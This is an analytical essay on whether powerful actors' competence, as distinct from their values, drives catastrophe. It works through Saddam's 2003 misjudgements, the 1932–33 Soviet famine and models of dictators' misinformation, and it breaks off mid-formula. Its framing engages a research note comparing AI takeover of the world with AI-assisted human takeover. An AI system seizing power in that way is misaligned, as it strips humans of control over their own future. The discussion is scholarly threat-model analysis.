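# Whether the competence of powerful actors, apart from their values, drives catastrophe

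## The claim that rulers' mistakes, apart from their aims, cause catastrophes

A ruler can cause a catastrophe by wanting it, by not caring whether it happens, or by making a mistake he would take back if he could. Scholars of war and dictatorship have long asked how much mistakes matter, and people who think about the future of artificial intelligence have recently taken up the question. If catastrophes come from bad aims, the remedy is to keep people with bad aims (and badly built AI systems) out of power. If many of them come from blunders, better information and advice could prevent a good deal of harm even while the same people stay in charge.

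Saddam Hussein's last war ended in a way he neither wanted nor expected. In early 2003, as an American-led army gathered in Kuwait, he ranked a ground invasion low among his worries. The *Iraqi Perspectives Project* (2006), a US Joint Forces Command study based on captured documents and dozens of interviews with former Iraqi leaders, describes his reasoning. He expected France and Russia to stop the war at the United Nations. If they failed, he expected the Americans to bomb for a while and go home. If the Americans did send troops, he expected Iraqi soldiers to kill so many of them that the United States would give up. The worst outcome he and many of his senior people seem to have imagined was an occupation of the south. He was so confident of surviving that he did not burn the oilfields or open the dams, because he would need the oil and the roads afterwards. The first bombs fell on 20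 March, and by 9 April his statue was being pulled down. His minister Tariq Aziz later said, "He thought that this war would not lead to this ending."

Saddam's defence plan was dreadful, but US Joint Forces Command judges that a better one would probably not have saved him, because the gap between the two armies was too wide. It would only have made him harder to beat. If one of his mistakes lost him the country, it was more likely his earlier handling of the suspicion that he had weapons of mass destruction. He had none, but according to Opinio Juris' *What Was Saddam Thinking?* (2006), which summarises a Pentagon study of the regime, he wanted others in the region to think he did, so he kept the matter vague. A few months before the war he decided that this had become too dangerous and chose to cooperate fully with the inspectors, but by then he had lied so often that nobody believed him.

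The general claim is that rulers' mistakes, independent of their aims, account for a large share of the catastrophes rulers cause.

### Davidson's version of the claim

Tom Davidson makes the claim bluntly in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought. He compares a future in which an AI system seizes control of the world with one in which a person or small group does so with the help of AI. Most of his argument concerns values. He thinks that today's AI models are kinder and more honest than people, and then asks how far this would hold for the kinds of AI and people that would actually seize power.

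Davidson's note gives competence only two short bullet points, one in the summary at the top and one under "Other considerations" near the end. In the summary, he describes AI as more competent than humans and better at handling tricky problems such as threats. In the later bullet, he writes that humans are more likely to do enormously stupid and harmful things in four areas: commitments, threats, simulations and the "vulnerable world hypothesis". A commitment binds an actor to a later action it might otherwise not take. A coercive threat is a promise to do harm unless someone meets a demand, and a ruler who handles one badly may end up doing the harm, which neither side wanted. The vulnerable world hypothesis is, roughly, the idea that some future invention could make civilisation very easy to destroy. Davidson does not explain what he means by simulations. He expects that an AI system that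 seized power would have to be extremely smart and so would avoid errors of this kind, which he thinks is "a very big deal".

The reasoning seems to be about selection. An AI system that takes over the world has to outmanoeuvre everybody, so its success is evidence of its ability. A person who takes over with AI's help may have shown only that he had the AI. This is plausible, but skill at gaining power may not carry over to using it. Saddam, for example, rose to the top in a country where army officers had staged one coup after another, and he stayed there for more than two decades, yet he misread Washington completely. Someone who shares Davidson's view could reply that a system able to outwit the whole world would have a much more general kind of ability than a gifted conspirator has. That may be right, but it is a guess, because no such system exists yet.

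Davidson calls *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* a "rough research note" and grants in passing that a human who followed AI advice could handle these problems equally well. He thinks the point about competence is very important but gives no historical case or estimate to support it. The point also received rather little scrutiny on LessWrong, an online forum where people debate AI risk. Nearly all the replies there are about values, such as whether the kindness of current models is real and whether a dictator would want other people around at all.

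### What competence and values mean

A ruler, or powerful actor, is a person, group, government, company or AI system whose decisions others cannot easily block or undo. A ruler's values, or aims, are the things it wants for their own sake, and they include how much it cares about others. Its competence is how well its decisions serve those aims, whatever they are.

A ruler can be competent in this sense and still do terrible harm. US Joint Forces Command reprints a conversation in which Saddam planned how to hold Kuwait. He wanted the security services to kill anyone who rebelled, and their children. When a minister asked about the rebels' little brothers and sisters, who might one day take revenge, Saddam told him to kill them all. The exchange shows no sign of a mistake. He chose a means that fit the problem as he saw it, and a better intelligence service would not have made him gentler.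 That harm came from his values. The loss of his regime in 2003 looks more like the result of mistakes, because keeping the regime was what he cared about most.

Competence has three parts, which can fail separately.

Information means how accurate an actor's beliefs are about the world and about other actors. Saddam's beliefs were badly wrong, largely because he punished people who brought him bad news. During the invasion his commanders reported one success after another. On 30 March, while American tanks were taking on fuel and ammunition a hundred miles south of Baghdad, his secretary instructed the foreign minister to tell France and Russia that Iraq was winning and would accept only an unconditional American withdrawal.

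Judgement is how well an actor chooses, given what it believes. Clean historical examples are hard to find, because a bad choice usually rests on a false belief. Saddam, for example, forbade his army to train seriously, kept neighbouring units from coordinating, and would not let it have maps of Baghdad. He thought a coup was the greatest danger he faced and did not believe the Americans would come, and given those beliefs his policy was not crazy. An invented case isolates judgement better. Suppose a ruler is considering threatening a neighbour to gain a province. He knows, correctly, that the threat has a one in ten chance of starting a war and will otherwise work. He values the province at 1 and would count the war as a loss of 100, so by his own values the threat has an expected value of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 100 = −9.1. If he makes the threat anyway, because he stops thinking once he notices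 that it will probably work, only his judgement has failed.

Execution is the ability to get a decision carried out as intended. Iraq secretly destroyed its banned weapons in the summer of 1991, and in August 1995 Saddam ordered full cooperation with the inspectors. Iraqi officials still acted as if they had something to hide, according to the Belfer Center's announcement of *Cheater's Dilemma*, a seminar by the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer. In her 2020 paper of the same title, Braut-Hegghammer attributes part of the regime's trouble to principal-agent problems, which arise when the person giving the orders and the people carrying them out have different interests or know different things.

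An error here is a decision that the actor would have rejected, by its own aims, with better information or judgement. In *Democracy by mistake*, a study of how autocrats lose power, Treisman (2020) similarly defines a mistake as a choice with a lower expected payoff than another feasible choice, given the real odds rather than the odds the ruler believes. He separates mistakes of information from mistakes of calculation, which correspond to information and judgement here. Under his definition, a bad result does not prove a mistake, since a ruler can lose a gamble that was worth taking. A ruler with only bad options can still make a mistake by picking one that is worse than another. This second point matters for Iraq, because Braut-Hegghammer describes a trap in which both further disclosures about past weapons and continued denial made other countries unlikely to lift sanctions.

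Incompetence is easy to confuse with recklessness and indifference. Suppose the ruler who wants the province still faces a one-in-ten chance of war and counts war as a loss of 100, but now values the province at 20. The threat is worth 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 100 = +8 to him, so he makes it. He is reckless, because he knows the risk and accepts it. Now suppose he values the province at 1, as before, but counts the war as a loss of only 5, because the dead will be conscripts and he does not care about conscripts. The threat is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = +0.4 to this indifferent ruler, so he makes it too. Neither ruler has made an error, and no briefing on the odds would change his mind, because he already has them right. The distinction matters for prevention because accurate advice would help only a ruler who had misjudged the odds.

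In real cases, the harm caused by a ruler's ignorance can be hard to separate from the harm caused by his aims, because his aims may partly explain his ignorance. A ruler who does not care about a famine, for example, has little reason to ask how bad it is. Indifference may also explain much of what looks like malice. One participant in the LessWrong discussion considers the objection that even brutal conquerors tend to be merely indifferent to human life, and replies that an AI system pursuing some alien goal would be indifferent too, so that the two cases hardly differ morally.

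### Four rival positions

The American side of the Iraq War can support opposite views on whether rulers' mistakes cause catastrophes, depending on why the United States invaded. *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (Stieb 2023) sorts twenty years of scholarship into two schools. The security school holds that the Bush administration invaded mainly to protect the United States from Iraq's weapons of mass destruction and links to terrorists. The hegemony school holds that the purpose was to preserve and extend American dominance. If the security school is right, a false belief was a major cause of the war, and an accurate report on Iraq's arsenal might have prevented it. If the hegemony school is right, such a report would have changed the administration's public case for war, but perhaps little else.

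People who favour hegemony explanations often hold a more general view that aims decide outcomes, because leaders' mistakes roughly cancel out over many decisions and many leaders. Much of formal political science proceeds as if this were true. Asterisk's *Democracy by Mistake* describes models in which democracy emerges as an equilibrium, the outcome that results when every actor chooses its best strategy against the others. Such models can be useful even if rulers blunder, provided the blunders are small or have no consistent direction. The blunders must also be correctable later, which a nuclear war would not be.

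The opposing view is that errors cause much of the harm. Davidson holds a version of it, and Treisman holds one about a different outcome, democratisation. Treisman reviewed 316 episodes of democratisation since 1800 and concluded that in more than two thirds of them the old rulers had not chosen democracy but had made mistakes while trying to prevent it. This is the best attempt at a count among the works discussed so far, but it has limits as evidence about catastrophe. Treisman looked only at cases in which democracy did arrive, he disclaims any general causal conclusion, and an autocrat's loss of power is not usually a catastrophe for anyone else. Still, if rulers blunder this often over keeping power, which they care about most, it would be surprising if they were careful about everything else.

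Incentives and structures might produce both rulers' aims and their errors. Scholars writing at Duck of Minerva, a blog on international politics, argue that Washington went to war in 2003 mainly to prevent a suspected Iraqi nuclear programme from shifting the balance of power quickly and heavily in Iraq's favour. They contrast this with the view of David Lake, another political scientist, that the war should push research on the causes of war towards how leaders actually behave. Part of this disagreement is about words. If a government responds sensibly to a false suspicion, Treisman would call the decision a mistake of information, however good the reasoning. The rest is substantive, because if a ruler's position produces the decision, replacing the ruler will not help. The Iraqi side fits this structural explanation quite well. Any dictator who fears a coup has reason to keep his generals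 apart and promote loyal men over able ones, which tends to leave him with a weak army and flattering reports. US Joint Forces Command describes Saddam's choices as logical within the Iraqi political system, though it blames the man as well as the regime.

Finally, competence might only amplify a ruler's existing aims. A participant in the LessWrong discussion says that the capacity to do harm or good grows with power, and the same may be true of skill. In April 1990 Saddam told the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat that Iraq would fight America and drive it out of the whole region. It is far from clear that the region would have been safer if he had been better at pursuing such goals. On this view, whether competence reduces catastrophe depends on who has it. Davidson's point about competence would then hold for rulers with tolerable aims but could fail badly for the rest.

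These positions lead to different expectations about wars, threats that somebody ends up carrying out, warnings that officials miss, false alarms that they believe, weapons of mass destruction that reach non-state groups, and harmful practices that persist for generations. The comparison should also include cases in which a ruler's blunder spared people, because counting only disasters would make errors look worse than they are. The same dispute extends to AI systems, the companies that build them, and rulers who take advice from AI.

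## How to tell a ruler's errors from a ruler's aims

Anyone who claims that mistakes cause a large share of catastrophes needs a way to divide the blame for a single catastrophe between the ruler's errors and his aims. A natural way is to compare what the ruler did with two things he could have done instead.

### The values gap and the competence gap

Let W be a score for outcomes by the standard of whoever is judging the ruler, such as the number of people who survive. Let a be the act the ruler took, and let a_W be the act with the highest score among those open to him. One more act matters: a_U is what the ruler would have picked, by his own aims, if he had known the truth and thought clearly. Each act gets its average score under the real odds, so that a ruler gains no credit for luck. The harm to explain is the distance between the best act and the one he took, and it splits like this:

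W(a_W) − W(a) = [W(a_W) − W(a_U)] + [W(a_U) − W(a)]

The two sides are always equal, because W(a_U) cancels. If the ruler pursued his aims without error, the harm in the first bracket, the values gap, would remain, while the harm in the second, the competence gap, would disappear. The split is only a way to keep questions about values and competence separate. Nobody observes a_U, so any number for it is a guess about what the ruler would have done if he had been better informed.

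Suppose a flood is heading for a town of 100 people, and only one of the two roads out will stay dry. W is the number of survivors. A ruler with good aims and an accurate map sends everybody down the dry road, and all 100 live. If his map is wrong, he sends most of them down the other road, and 40 live. A ruler who wants the townspeople dead and has an accurate map posts his soldiers on the dry road, and 10 live. If his map is wrong, he posts most of the soldiers in the wrong place, and 30 live.

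| Survivors | Wrong map | Accurate map |
|---|---|---|
| Good aims | 40 | 100 |
| Bad aims | 30 | 10 |

Suppose a ruler has bad aims and a wrong map, and 70 of the 100 people who could have lived die. If his map is corrected first, the number of survivors falls from 30 to 10. If his aims are then corrected too, it rises to 100. By this calculation, competence accounts for −20 of the 70 deaths and values for 90. The minus sign means that his mistake saved 20 people, and some historical blunders seem to have limited harm in the same way.

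If we correct his aims first, survivors rise from 30 to 40, so his values account for 10 of the 70 deaths. Correcting the map then raises survivors from 40 to 100, so his competence accounts for the other 60. The wrong map therefore saved 20 lives if we correct the map first, but caused 60 deaths if we correct his aims first. Competence accounts for either −29% or 86% of the deaths, and the facts of the case give no reason to prefer one figure over the other.

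A ruler's aims and errors interact. An accurate map saves 60 lives under the kind ruler and leads to 20 more deaths under the murderous one, so its effect depends on who holds it. If it saved 20 people under either ruler, the order of correcting aims and errors would not matter, and a single percentage would make sense. Averaging the two orders gives 50 to values and 20 to competence (game theorists call this the Shapley value). These numbers add up to the full 70, but they do not describe what would happen if the ruler got a better map.

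The order in which we correct a ruler's beliefs and aims should fit the decision. An adviser who cannot replace the ruler wants to know what happens when only the ruler's beliefs change. This means correcting beliefs first, as the definitions of the two gaps do. Someone choosing between a cruel candidate and a kind one, both equally ignorant, should correct aims first. Davidson's comparison between human and AI rule changes both beliefs and aims, so a good answer needs all four numbers in the table.

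### Why behaviour alone cannot settle it

We can identify a ruler's errors only if we know his aims, which people usually infer from what he did. Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this inference cannot succeed without further assumptions. They were writing about computer programs that learn what people want by watching them, but the proof applies to any observer who infers someone's aims from their behavior.

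Their set-up has three parts. A reward function, R, represents the actor's aims by giving a value to each action in each situation. A policy, π, specifies what the actor would do in every situation. A planner, p, turns the aims into the policy, so that p(R) = π, and it includes all the actor's intelligence, biases and false beliefs. An observer sees the policy and tries to infer the reward function and the planner. Mindermann and Armstrong assume the observer knows the whole policy, including what the actor would do in situations that never arise, which is far more than any historian will know.

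A ruler's behaviour alone does not reveal the ruler's aims, because any behaviour is compatible with any aims if the observer is free to assume that the ruler is irrational in the right way. Formally, for any policy π (the behaviour) and any reward function (the aims), there is a planner that turns that reward function into π. One such planner produces π no matter what reward function it is given.

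Preferring simple explanations of an actor's behaviour does not rule out silly ones. Mindermann and Armstrong measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes it out. Every explanation has to reproduce the actor's policy (what he does in each situation), so none can be much simpler than the policy itself. Some of the silliest are barely more complex than that. One is that the actor wants nothing and merely follows the policy. Another is that he values exactly what he does and does it perfectly, which amounts to saying that a ruler must have wanted whatever he brought about.

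Worse, every explanation has an opposite that fits the same behavior. For any planner p, the negative planner −p treats each reward function as if it were the opposite one, so pairing −p with the reversed aims, −R, gives the same policy as pairing p with R. Writing the opposite explanation takes only a few extra symbols, so a preference for simplicity gives almost no reason to choose between the two.

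A rational murderer in the flooded town has an accurate map and wants as few survivors as possible, so he puts his soldiers on the dry road, and 10 people live. An "anti-rational" humanitarian with the same map wants as many survivors as possible but always picks the act that is worst by his own aims, so he does the same. The murderer has made no error, so his values gap is 90 and his competence gap is 0. The humanitarian's values gap is 0 and his competence gap is 90. We can't tell them apart by watching what they do in later floods, because they would act alike in every possible situation.

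Parts of the result are less certain than others. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and in a contrived enough language the sensible explanation could be the shortest. Mindermann and Armstrong conjecture that the explanation most people would find reasonable is much longer than the silly ones, but the mirror-image argument does not depend on this conjecture.

Nobody believes in the anti-rational humanitarian. People judge each other's motives all the time and often agree. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that people must share assumptions about what counts as roughly rational and what others are likely to want, and that these assumptions do not come from observation alone. A historian needs only modest assumptions, such as that rulers do not systematically defeat themselves and would mostly rather keep power than lose it. The theorem is a reason to state these assumptions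 explicitly, especially when two historians reach opposite verdicts on the same act.

### Evidence that helps

Private records are the most obvious help. A secret letter is still behaviour, so the theorem applies to it too. It helps only if people lie less to their accomplices than to the public, which seems true most of the time. That is why Saddam's talk with his ministers about killing rebels' children is useful evidence of his aims.

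One way to tell a ruler's errors from his aims is to look at how he reacts when he learns the facts. If he made an error, meaning he would have chosen differently with better information, he should change course once he gets it. If he carries on, he probably meant the harm or did not mind it. His reaction is harder to interpret if he finds out too late to stop, or changes course only because the harm has begun to hurt him.

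Who was harmed can also help distinguish a ruler's errors from his aims. Other things being equal, a mistake about the size of a harvest should hurt the people he likes about as much as the people he dislikes. Harm that falls mainly on people he dislikes suggests that it reflects his aims. But a ruler may also know less about people he distrusts, and then his errors will fall mainly on them too.

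A ruler who hides a disaster knows about it. But hiding it is poor evidence of what he wanted, because people hide failures as readily as crimes.

All of this is indirect, because a historian sees events happen only once, whereas researchers can give an AI model the same task many times and see how consistent its mistakes are.

### The Soviet famine of 1932–33

The Soviet famine is a good test because historians have argued for forty years about whether it came from Stalin's errors or his aims. Estimates of the dead range from 5 to 10.8 million (Markevich, Naumenko and Qian, 2024, *The Causes of Ukrainian Famine Mortality, 1932-33*), and about 40% of the deaths occurred in Ukraine. From late 1929 Stalin's government forced peasants into collective farms and took their grain to feed the towns and pay for imported machinery. Peasants slaughtered or neglected the animals they had to give up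 to the collectives, and the number of horses fell by 42% between 1929 and 1932. The harvest was poor in 1931 and worse in 1932. The state kept collecting grain, and deaths from hunger peaked in early 1933.

Robert Conquest's *The Harvest of Sorrow* (1986) is the classic statement of the case that Stalin intended the famine in Ukraine. According to the London Review of Books' review, Conquest held that Stalin organised and maintained it as a deliberate act of genocide against the Ukrainian people. In remarks published by the World Socialist Web Site (2023), the historian Stephen Wheatcroft recalls Conquest's claim that Stalin "wanted a famine" and contrasts it with the conclusion he and R. W. Davies reached in their book.

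Davies and Wheatcroft's *Stalin and the Soviet Famine of 1932-33* (2006) gives the best short version of the case for policy failure. In their account, the Soviet leaders badly misunderstood farming. They expected tractors to replace horses within a few years, and in the spring and summer of 1931 they expected a record harvest. Before the crisis began that year, Stalin would have dismissed talk of mass hunger as counter-revolutionary propaganda, and even at the 1932 harvest he still insisted that the crop was bigger than the previous year's. These were all mistakes about the facts, and they worked against his own aims, because the state ended up with much less grain to export and store than it had planned.

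#### The secret papers

Davies and Wheatcroft found no order to starve anyone and no hint of one in the Politburo's top-secret decisions. In private, Stalin's closest associates wrote about the hunger as an evil that the authorities ought to reduce, and blamed it on the peasants and bad local organisation. In their reports, the secret police criticised local officials for taking away peasants' food and treated this as a breach of the party line. Davies and Wheatcroft question who could have been carrying out a starvation policy that neither the party leaders nor the secret police knew of.

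The economist Michael Ellman, whose criticism they were answering, replied in *Stalin and the Soviet Famine of 1932–33 Revisited* (2007) that a missing document proves little. For instance, nobody has found a 1937 Politburo decision authorising torture, but he thinks one almost certainly existed. He also quotes a speech from February 1933, at the height of the famine, in which Stalin repeated the slogan that he who does not work shall not eat and applied it to people who idled and expected others to feed them. Within weeks an official report noted that rural organisations were taking the slogan literally.

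The two sides even disagree about the meaning of a letter on the hunger that Stanislav Kosior, the party leader in Ukraine, wrote to Stalin on 15 March 1933. Davies and Wheatcroft stress that it ends with an urgent request for grain, which would be odd if Stalin was known to want peasants to starve. Ellman stresses a remark in it that hunger had not yet taught many collective farmers good sense, and infers that Kosior expected Stalin to like the idea of hunger as a teacher. Both readings are reasonable, but under either one Kosior may not have written what he really thought. Private records have this weakness in a regime where everyone fears the person they are writing to.

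#### What Stalin did when he learned the facts

Stalin changed course somewhat. Davies and Wheatcroft report that the government cut the national plan for grain collection from 23.5 to 19.6 million tons, and the plan for Ukraine's peasant farms, in several steps, from 5.83 to 3.77 million. Exports fell to 1.8 million tons from 4.8 million the year before. Between February and July 1933 the Politburo issued 35 secret decisions that sent small amounts of food to the countryside, mainly to Ukraine and the North Caucasus. Bread rations in the towns also shrank, which suggests that the shortage was real.

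Ellman gives this little weight. A government may cut its quotas after a bad harvest only because there is no grain to take. He estimates that the 1.8 million tons of grain exported would have fed more than five million people for a year. He also compares the relief effort with that of 1891–92, when the Tsar's government started earlier in the year and gave more grain to a smaller population. That famine killed roughly 8% as many people.

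Stalin also did things in these months that are hard to explain by false beliefs about the harvest. On 22 January 1933 he banned peasants from leaving Ukraine and the North Caucasus. Ellman reports that by 20 March the police had picked up 225,000 people under the ban and sent 87% of them home, where many faced hunger again. He guesses that the ban may have caused 150,000 deaths. He also suggests that starvation served as a cheap substitute for plans to deport two million peasants, which the leadership scaled back in the same months. He bases this mostly on timing and cost. Davies and Wheatcroft say the plans were scaled back because the regions meant to receive the deportees could not cope with them.

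#### What he concealed

During the famine of 1921–22, Lenin's government admitted what was happening and accepted American help, which saved many lives. Stalin did neither in 1933. Davies and Wheatcroft attribute this partly to a shortage of foreign currency and partly to his unwillingness to expose the failure of collectivisation, and they call it a crime of omission. Ellman estimates, very crudely, that half a million tons of imported grain would have prevented 1.5 million deaths. The secrecy shows that Stalin knew people were starving. It is equally consistent with his hiding a blunder or a massacre, but in either case he let people die to keep up appearances, and better information would not have stopped him.

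#### Whom the famine spared

The newest evidence is statistical, and Markevich and colleagues started with a food account. Ukraine harvested 9.1 million tons of grain in 1932, down from 16.8 million in 1931. The state took 4.2 million tons, which left rural Ukraine with about 0.5 kilograms per person per day against an estimated need of 0.778. If the state had taken nothing from the countryside, rural Ukraine would have had 1.01 kilograms per person. If the harvest had fed only Ukraine, including its towns, each person there would have had 0.79. The other republics grew enough to feed themselves.

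The 0.79 is only slightly above the 0.778 needed, and it overstates the grain available to eat. It includes grain that farmers had to keep for seed and ignores losses in storage and transport, which one contemporary put at about 5%. But the 0.778 is a population average based on official Soviet guidelines for what people of each sex, age and occupation needed in order to work, and people can survive on less. So the account shows fairly well that Ukraine could have avoided mass death, though perhaps not hunger.

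Markevich and colleagues then asked who died. No records give famine deaths by ethnic group, so they looked at whether places with more ethnic Ukrainians had more deaths. They used yearly figures for 19 provinces in Russia, Ukraine and Belarus, most of them dug out of archives that were closed until the Soviet Union fell. Their basic equation, leaving out some controls, is:

mortality in year t+1 = β × (Ukrainian share × famine year) + γ × (grain per person × famine year) + province effects + year effects

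The province effects control for anything permanent about a province, and the year effects for anything that affected every province at once. If poor harvests explain who died, γ should be negative, because places with more grain should have had fewer deaths. If Ukrainians suffered more than others whose provinces had equally good harvests, β should be positive.

They found a clearly positive β, and no sign that places with more grain did better. For two provinces with the same weather and the same share of townspeople, one entirely Ukrainian and the other with no Ukrainians, the equation predicts 51 more famine deaths per 1,000 people in the Ukrainian one. Average mortality in normal years was 21 per 1,000. The historian Mark Tauger had argued, in an exchange of letters with Conquest, that the famine was worst in Ukraine and the Kuban largely because their harvests were much smaller than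 anyone had realised. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the lack of evidence that places with more grain did better.

The estimate that people quote comes from setting β to zero, which removes the bias from the equation. With the bias included, the equation gives 4.97 million deaths in 1933 across the three republics, against 2.72 million in a normal year, which implies about 2.26 million famine deaths. (This is lower than most historians' totals, partly because it leaves out Kazakhstan.) Without the bias, it gives 3.23 million deaths, or 0.51 million above normal. Removing the bias therefore eliminates 77% of the famine deaths. The same calculation for Ukraine alone gives 92%.

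Nineteen provinces is a small sample, and places with many Ukrainians might have differed in some way that nobody measured. Several checks make this less likely. The pattern also appears in Russia and Belarus, and among districts within a single province. Other ethnic minorities did not die at unusual rates, and Ukrainian areas did not do especially badly in the 1892 famine under the Tsar. Heavier grain collection is a plausible mechanism. At a given level of production, the state took a share of the harvest 18 percentage points larger from a wholly Ukrainian province than from one with no Ukrainians. Markevich and colleagues estimate that this accounts for about half of the total effect.

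So the famine did track Stalin's dislikes. That does not mean that 92% of the deaths in Ukraine belong in the values gap. The figure is an estimate of how many fewer people would have died if Ukrainians had died at the same rate as everyone else, and an unequal death rate can have several causes. In *The political economic causes of the Soviet Great Famine, 1932–33*, an earlier version of the study, the evidence fits a regime that targeted Ukrainians in order to control grain better than one that meant to exterminate them. Markevich and colleagues also discuss a theory about information. Officials could not tell a failed harvest from peasants hiding grain, so they refused to lower their demands until they had proof. If they distrusted Ukrainians most, they would have been slowest to believe them. Part of the bias would then be an error, though one that grew out of hostility. (In the Chinese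 famine of 1959–61, where distrust of local reports may also have played a part, the Party's own rural heartland suffered badly.)

The state's targets from 1928 are evidence that misinformation does not fully explain the famine. Four years before it, planners meant to leave a wholly Ukrainian province 0.275 kilograms less grain per person per day than a province with no Ukrainians and the same expected production, a difference of about a third of the official food requirement. But the plan would not have starved anyone if harvests had been as large as the planners expected. Markevich and colleagues therefore leave open when the regime decided to let people die. It may have meant to from the beginning, but planners in 1928 would then have to have secretly known how bad the 1932 harvest would be. It is much easier to believe that the regime at first meant only to take more grain from the Ukrainians,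 and kept doing so when the harvest failed.

#### How the famine divides

Other estimates show why none of these percentages can be the share of deaths due to aims or to error. Naumenko (2021), in *The Political Economy of Famine*, finds that collectivisation explains up to 52% of the excess deaths in Ukraine and weather up to 8.1%. Added to the 92% for bias, these figures total over 150%. The studies use different data and methods, but the total could exceed 100% even if they used the same ones. Each figure is the share of deaths that would disappear if one cause were removed and the others stayed, and when causes work together, as in the flooded town, the same death can count several times.

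Scholars still dispute the weather's role in the famine. In *The Environmental Economy of the Soviet Famine in Ukraine in 1933*, Tauger (2023) accuses Naumenko of omitting and misrepresenting evidence about the agricultural disasters of 1931 and 1932. In *Response to Professor Tauger's Comments*, Naumenko (2023) concedes that she oversimplified some of the historical background but says that Tauger did not address most of her statistical results. If Tauger is right about the weather, better-informed leaders could have saved less of the harvest than Naumenko's figures imply.

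Some of the dispute over intent matters less here than it does in a courtroom. Ellman argues that a man who exports grain in a famine, knowing that people will die as a result, intends their deaths in the sense that English judges have given the word. He thinks Davies and Wheatcroft count only deaths that were the purpose of an act. Both kinds of death reflect a ruler's aims, because a ruler who foresees deaths and accepts them for the sake of his factories has made no mistake by his own standards. The historians are close on this point. Davies and Wheatcroft write that Stalin cared more about industrialisation than about peasants' lives, and they quote a 2003 letter in which Conquest himself denied that Stalin inflicted the famine on purpose. By then Conquest thought that Stalin could have prevented it but put other Soviet interests first, "thus consciously abetting it".

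Historians still dispute what Stalin believed when he refused grain to a starving region. Davies and Wheatcroft say he may have thought the towns would starve otherwise, wrongly believed that the peasants had hidden stores, or wanted the peasants dead. They think nobody can tell which it was for any particular decision, and Mindermann and Armstrong's proof implies that nobody will ever be able to tell from the decisions alone.

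Stalin's errors probably caused most of the catastrophe up to the summer of 1932, and his aims caused most of it afterwards. Even the claim about the earlier period is a little uncertain, because collectivisation was an error only if Stalin would have rejected it had he known the results. He lost grain, animals and millions of workers, but he gained control of the countryside, and grain production in the Ukrainian areas had recovered by 1936. He might have gone ahead more slowly, or he might have accepted the losses.

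Ellman accepts that two good harvests would have prevented the famine, except perhaps among the herders of Kazakhstan. He also thinks a government that put feeding people first might well have fed everyone despite two bad harvests. If he is right on both counts, and if bad policy did much to ruin the harvests, then Stalin could have avoided most of the deaths if he had been well informed, even with the same aims, or if he had been kinder, even with the same illusions.

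## How rulers come to be misinformed and badly advised

Stalin's illusions about the harvest came from reports. Rulers rarely see a field, a regiment or a foreign capital for themselves, so they rely on reports that have usually passed through several people with something to gain or lose from the contents.

Small exaggerations by officials can badly mislead a ruler, even if he reasons correctly from the figures he receives. Suppose a village has a poor harvest of 100 tons. The village head reports it to the county, the county to the province, the province to a ministry, and the ministry to the ruler. At each of these four steps, an official adds 10% to avoid being associated with a failure, so the ruler reads that the village has 146 tons. If he means to take 30% of the crop, he orders 44 tons, which leaves the village 56 tons instead of the 70 he intended.

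If a ruler knew that every official inflated his figures by 10%, he could correct for it. Usually he doesn't know who exaggerates, and if he marks down all the figures to be safe, an honest official looks like a failure and soon learns to exaggerate too. The ruler also has limited ways to check. He can weigh the grain that reaches the city, but he needs an inspector to find out how much the village has left, and the inspector also has a boss to please and a career to protect. Other things, such as how hard a foreign army will fight, can't be measured in advance by anyone.

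### Why fear hides discontent

Fear makes rulers' information and advice worse. *The Dictator's Dilemma* (Wintrobe 1998) argues that the more people fear a ruler, the less he knows about what they think of him, and so the more reason he has to fear them. It tells the story of the Roman emperor Nero, who was prouder of his lyre playing than of anything else he did. Greek cities sent him their music prizes, and some of their envoys begged him to sing and then applauded wildly. Nero concluded that only the Greeks really listened to music, and he could not have learned otherwise from people who depended on his favour.

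Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?*, turned this into a small model and found that the conclusion holds only some of the time. In the model, a popular ruler always gets cheers. An unpopular one gets them with probability q, which rises with repression, because people who are frightened enough will cheer for anybody. If the ruler's chance of being popular was p to begin with, then after hearing cheers it is

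p / (p + (1 − p)q)

Suppose p is 40%. In a mild regime, where q is 0.1, hearing cheers should raise the ruler's estimate of the chance that he is popular to 87%. In a brutal regime, where q is 0.9, it should raise his estimate only to 43%, so he learns almost nothing from the cheers.

He then has to decide whether to call out the security forces. Doing so always saves him, but he loses some of the value of holding power, though less in a more repressive state. Suppose q is 0.5, so that the cheers make it 57% likely that he is popular, and that calling out the forces would lose him half of that value. He will not call them out, because a 57% chance of keeping everything is better than the certainty of keeping half. If a 43% chance that he is unpopular is enough for his opponents to act, he falls whenever the cheers were false. Gehlbach and his co-authors see the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu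 as a ruler who took this risk and fell. In December 1989 he spoke from a balcony in Bucharest to a crowd that party officials had assembled. He visibly expected support, but the crowd jeered, and four days later he was dead.

A more repressive ruler avoids Ceaușescu's fate by calling out the troops whatever the crowd does. So Wintrobe's conclusion that fear makes a ruler less safe can fail for the most brutal regimes, which survive without knowing what people think. His premise that fear deprives rulers of information still holds, and it matters more for catastrophes, because a ruler whose soldiers protect him from discontent he can't measure still can't respond to a famine he hasn't heard of.

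### Loyal advisers and able ones

A ruler whose subjects are frightened of him may still prefer not to hire clever people to find things out for him. The economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin have spent some twenty years explaining why. In a 2013 Moscow Times article, *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent*, one of them sums up their early paper on dictators and their viziers: able subordinates tend to notice when a leader is weak and change sides.

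*Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) presents a later version, in which a ruler does not know whether he is vulnerable to a challenger. He can take precautions, which leave him somewhat worse off but always save him, or skip them, which is fatal if he is vulnerable. He hires an adviser to tell him which to do. The adviser's competence, θ, is the probability that he reads the situation correctly, and it ranges from a half (a coin toss) to one. An honest adviser earns a wage, w. An adviser who tells a vulnerable ruler that he is safe gets a reward, R, from the challenger if the ruler falls, and a punishment, π, if the ruler survives. The ruler does not know how large R is.

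If q is the chance that the ruler is vulnerable, an adviser who sees danger will lie about it when

R > w + (w + π) × (1 − q)(1 − θ) / qθ

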